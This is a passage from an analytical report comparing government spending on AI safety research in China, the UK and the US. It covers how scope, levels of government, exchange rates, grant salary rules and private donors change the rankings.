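It is fairer to compare grant programmes with each other. The three NSFC calls set aside about 11.6 million yuan ($1.6 million) for broad-scope safety over their whole duration. The two British programmes have £32 million, of which at most £26.4 million ($35 million) is British public money, since OpenAI gave £5.6 million. That is 22 times the Chinese amount, but the true ratio is lower because the Canadian government and several private donors paid for part of the £26.4 million. Even if British public money made up only half of it, the UK would have put 11 times as much as China into dedicated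 safety grants. This comparison leaves out safety research funded through general competitions in both countries.

Multi-year totals also can't be meaningfully compared with the Chinese total, which covers only 2025. AISI's four-year budget and the October addition come to £360 million ($483 million), which is 54 times the Chinese total. On an annual basis, AISI's planned £60 million is 9 times the Chinese total, or 15 times if the October addition raises it to £100 million.

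Scope matters most in the comparison with the United States. NIST's $55 million covers AI research and measurement in general. CAISI's work is closer to the narrow scope, although it includes cybersecurity. The table shows how many times larger the American figure is in each pairing.

| | China, narrow scope ($4.1 million) | China, broad scope ($8.9 million) |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI ($11 million) | 2.7 | 1.2 |
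| All NIST AI research ($55 million) | 13.5 | 6.2 |

A selective comparison could make China look negligent, by setting its narrow-scope spending against everything NIST spends on AI, or nearly equal to the US, by setting its broad-scope spending against CAISI's alone. It is more consistent to compare narrow-scope spending with CAISI's and broad-scope spending with NIST's total, but that total probably includes work that would not count as safety research even under the broad scope.

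The comparison depends nearly as much on which levels of government are counted. Without Shanghai's money, the Chinese total falls to about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), all from the central government. CAISI's budget is about 8 times that amount and AISI's 62 times.

Colvin and colleagues treat American states, cities and tribal governments as the counterpart of Chinese local governments, so a comparison that includes Shanghai should also include what American states spend. States help fund public universities, some of which do AI safety research, and none of that money is in the American figures above. Comparing only central governments avoids this problem but probably leaves out more of China's spending than of America's.

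The British and Chinese figures also use different definitions of research. DSIT lists AISI's entire budget as research and development, although AISI has also tested more than 30 models. An estimate that excludes CAICT's routine product tests should exclude any similar work at AISI. If only a quarter of AISI's budget went to new methods, the share assumed earlier for a hypothetical Chinese testing team, that would be £16.5 million ($22 million). This is still 2.5 times the Chinese total but less than the $27 million estimate based on papers. The real share is probably much higher, because tests of the most advanced models usually require new methods.

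Under US rules, building a research facility counts as research spending only if a research programme needs the facility, and ordinary office space does not count. Much of CAICT's 2.45 billion yuan "innovation base" might therefore not qualify, even if safety researchers worked there.

### Exchange rates and salaries

The 210 million yuan of direct NSFC funding for AI in 2018 is the best Chinese figure for testing the effect of exchange rates and salary rules. Colvin and colleagues converted it to $32 million at a market rate of about 6.6 yuan to the dollar.

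Purchasing power parity instead measures how many yuan it takes to buy in China what a dollar buys in the United States. Prices are generally lower in China, so this rate is lower than the market exchange rate. At an assumed round rate of 4 yuan to the dollar, the same grants are worth about $53 million. At 3.5 yuan, they would be worth $60 million.

Purchasing power parity is better for comparing salaries, because a Chinese university pays its students and staff at Chinese prices. The market rate is better for imported equipment, including advanced chips, which cost a Chinese laboratory at least as much as an American one. An estimate can also use both rates. In the central estimate for Shanghai AI Laboratory, staff cost 44.8 million yuan and computing costs 20 million. Converting the staff costs at a purchasing power parity rate of 4 yuan to the dollar and the computing at the current market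 rate of about 7.2 gives $14 million. Converting everything at the market rate gives $9 million, and at purchasing power parity $16 million.

The salary rules also make Chinese grants look smaller. An NSF grant can cover two months' pay for senior researchers, while an NSFC grant can't cover any. Colvin and colleagues also found signs that an NSFC grant can't cover the full pay of junior researchers, such as doctoral students and postdocs. NSF grants have no such limit. An NSFC grant could therefore be smaller than an NSF grant for an identical project.

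A hypothetical project has direct costs of 1 million yuan, including 130,000 for two months of the lead scientist's time and 300,000 for junior researchers' salaries. An American grant could cover the full million. A Chinese grant would cover 870,000 yuan, or only 720,000 if the university also had to pay half of the junior researchers' salaries.

The table applies these proportions to the 2018 grants to show how much the rules could matter. The adjustments are cumulative. The first adds overhead, at an assumed 20 percent of direct costs, because American research grants usually help pay for the university's overhead and the 210 million yuan does not.

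| What the figure includes | Million yuan | $ million, market rate | $ million, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, as Colvin and colleagues found it | 210 | 32 | 53 |
| Plus overhead | 252 | 38 | 63 |
| Plus two months of lead scientists' pay | 283 | 43 | 71 |
| Plus half of junior researchers' pay | 334 | 51 | 83 |

Together, the adjustments raise the figure from $32 million to $83 million, a factor of 2.6. The exchange rate contributes slightly more to the increase than overhead and salaries combined. China's position does not change, because US civilian agencies reported $654.4 million in their AI category for fiscal year 2020. The NSFC's AI grants rise from about a twentieth of that sum to about an eighth. Both fractions are too low for China as a whole, since they compare one Chinese agency's grants with the spending of many American agencies.

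The salary rules are also why Colvin and colleagues ruled out comparing the NSFC with the NSF alone. Adjustments like those in the table might make this comparison possible, but they would require data on how Chinese universities actually pay their junior researchers.

Safety grants follow the same rules. The same proportional adjustment would raise the 5.1 million yuan in the NSFC calls for 2025 to about 8 million yuan, or $2 million at purchasing power parity, which is still a small fraction of CAISI's budget. An estimator who had already counted university salaries elsewhere would have to leave out the salary adjustment.

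### How the ranking changes

The next table ranks China, the UK and the US under the choices discussed above, in millions of dollars a year. The UK figure is AISI's budget for 2025/26, and the US figure is CAISI's for 2026 except where the row says otherwise. The EU is missing because it has no usable total.

| Choice | China | US | UK | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented floor only, broad scope | 0.7 | 11 | 89 | UK, US, China |
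| Central government money only, broad scope | 1.4 | 11 | 89 | UK, US, China |
| Floor plus additions, narrow scope | 4.1 | 11 | 89 | UK, US, China |
| Floor plus additions, broad scope | 8.9 | 11 | 89 | UK, US, China |
| The same, against all NIST AI research | 8.9 | 55 | 89 | UK, US, China |
| The same, against CAISI, with yuan at purchasing power parity | 16 | 11 | 89 | UK, China, US |
| Estimate from papers, central values | 27 | 11 | 89 | UK, China, US |
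| Floor plus additions, all inputs high | 38 | 11 | 89 | UK, China, US |
| Estimate from papers, all inputs high | 260 | 11 | 89 | China, UK, US |

The UK comes first in every row but the last. AISI's budget is about 638 million yuan. To match that, the estimate from papers would need an average cost of 1.6 million yuan per paper, about three times the assumed figure, if the number of papers and the public share stay at their central values. At purchasing power parity, the required cost falls to about 900,000 yuan per paper. That isn't impossible for research that uses a lot of computing, but it seems high for an average that includes many student projects.

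This comparison also favours China, because the estimate from papers covers researchers across the country, including 20 university groups, while the UK figure covers a single institute. Including salaries and grants for safety research at British universities would raise the UK figure. The UK therefore fairly clearly spends more than China, but the difference could be anywhere from about twofold to more than a hundredfold without any of the assumptions about China being absurd.

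Whether China or the United States spends more is much less certain. The answer depends on the exchange rate, the estimation method and whether the US figure covers only CAISI or all of NIST. Including the missing NSF grants could settle some of these cases. At purchasing power parity, China spends about $5 million a year more than CAISI, so safety grants of just over that amount would put the United States back in front. The $28 million requested for CAISI in 2027 would do the same, and would also slightly exceed the central estimate from Chinese papers.

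The US position could also change quickly because CAISI's budget is so small. An extra $17 million would multiply it by 2.5 but would raise AISI's by less than a fifth. A ranking based on 2026 budgets could therefore be out of date a year later, even if China's spending stayed the same.

### Companies and donors

Public spending is a fair measure of how much governments choose to pay for AI safety research, but a poor guide to how much of this research a country does. In the US and the UK, companies and foundations fund a good deal of it, and governments may spend less as a result.

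The Alignment Project combines public and private money. Its first backers included the British and Canadian safety institutes, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Counting the whole £27 million as public would overstate public funding by at least 26 percent because of OpenAI's share alone. But a count limited to the British government's share would leave out money that AISI helped to attract for the same research.

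DSIT estimates that each pound of public research funding attracts an average of £2 in private research spending. At that rate, AISI's £66 million would attract £132 million of private money a year. But the average covers every field of science, and the ratio for AI safety could be very different. OpenAI contributes about 26 pence to the Alignment Project for each pound from the other funders, several of which are also private.

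Some private support is given in kind, which makes it hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million from the government. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so neither amount belongs in a safety total here. If the credits are priced at what a customer would pay, providing them probably costs the companies less than £200 million. Developers also give AISI access to their models for testing, and its budget doesn't show what that access is worth.

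Including private money can change the comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies and donors spend $100 million a year on safety research and their Chinese counterparts spend $10 million. Adding CAISI's $11 million and the Chinese public total of $8.9 million gives $111 million for the United States and $19 million for China. American spending would then be nearly 6 times Chinese spending, compared with 1.2 times when only public money is counted.

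Private spending totals are unknown, but it is reasonable to assume that the United States has more private money for safety research than China. Nick Corvino's account of independent Chinese researchers describes a field with few donors, and leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance. If that assumption is right, public funding covers most of China's safety research but a much smaller share of America's, so comparing only public funding makes China's effort look closer to America's than it is. Large private projects in China, such as Z.AI's interpretability work, would narrow the gap.

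The line between public and private is also less clear in China. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Unicom take part in AI standards work or research grants, and the Chinese total leaves out whatever they spend. Colvin and colleagues point out that the Chinese state also has more influence over private companies than Western governments have over theirs. When the Chinese government requires a safety test and a company pays for it, the spending appears in no public budget, even though it results partly from a government decision. The same is true of tests that Western laws require, so excluding company spending could hide part of what governments do for AI safety in all four places.
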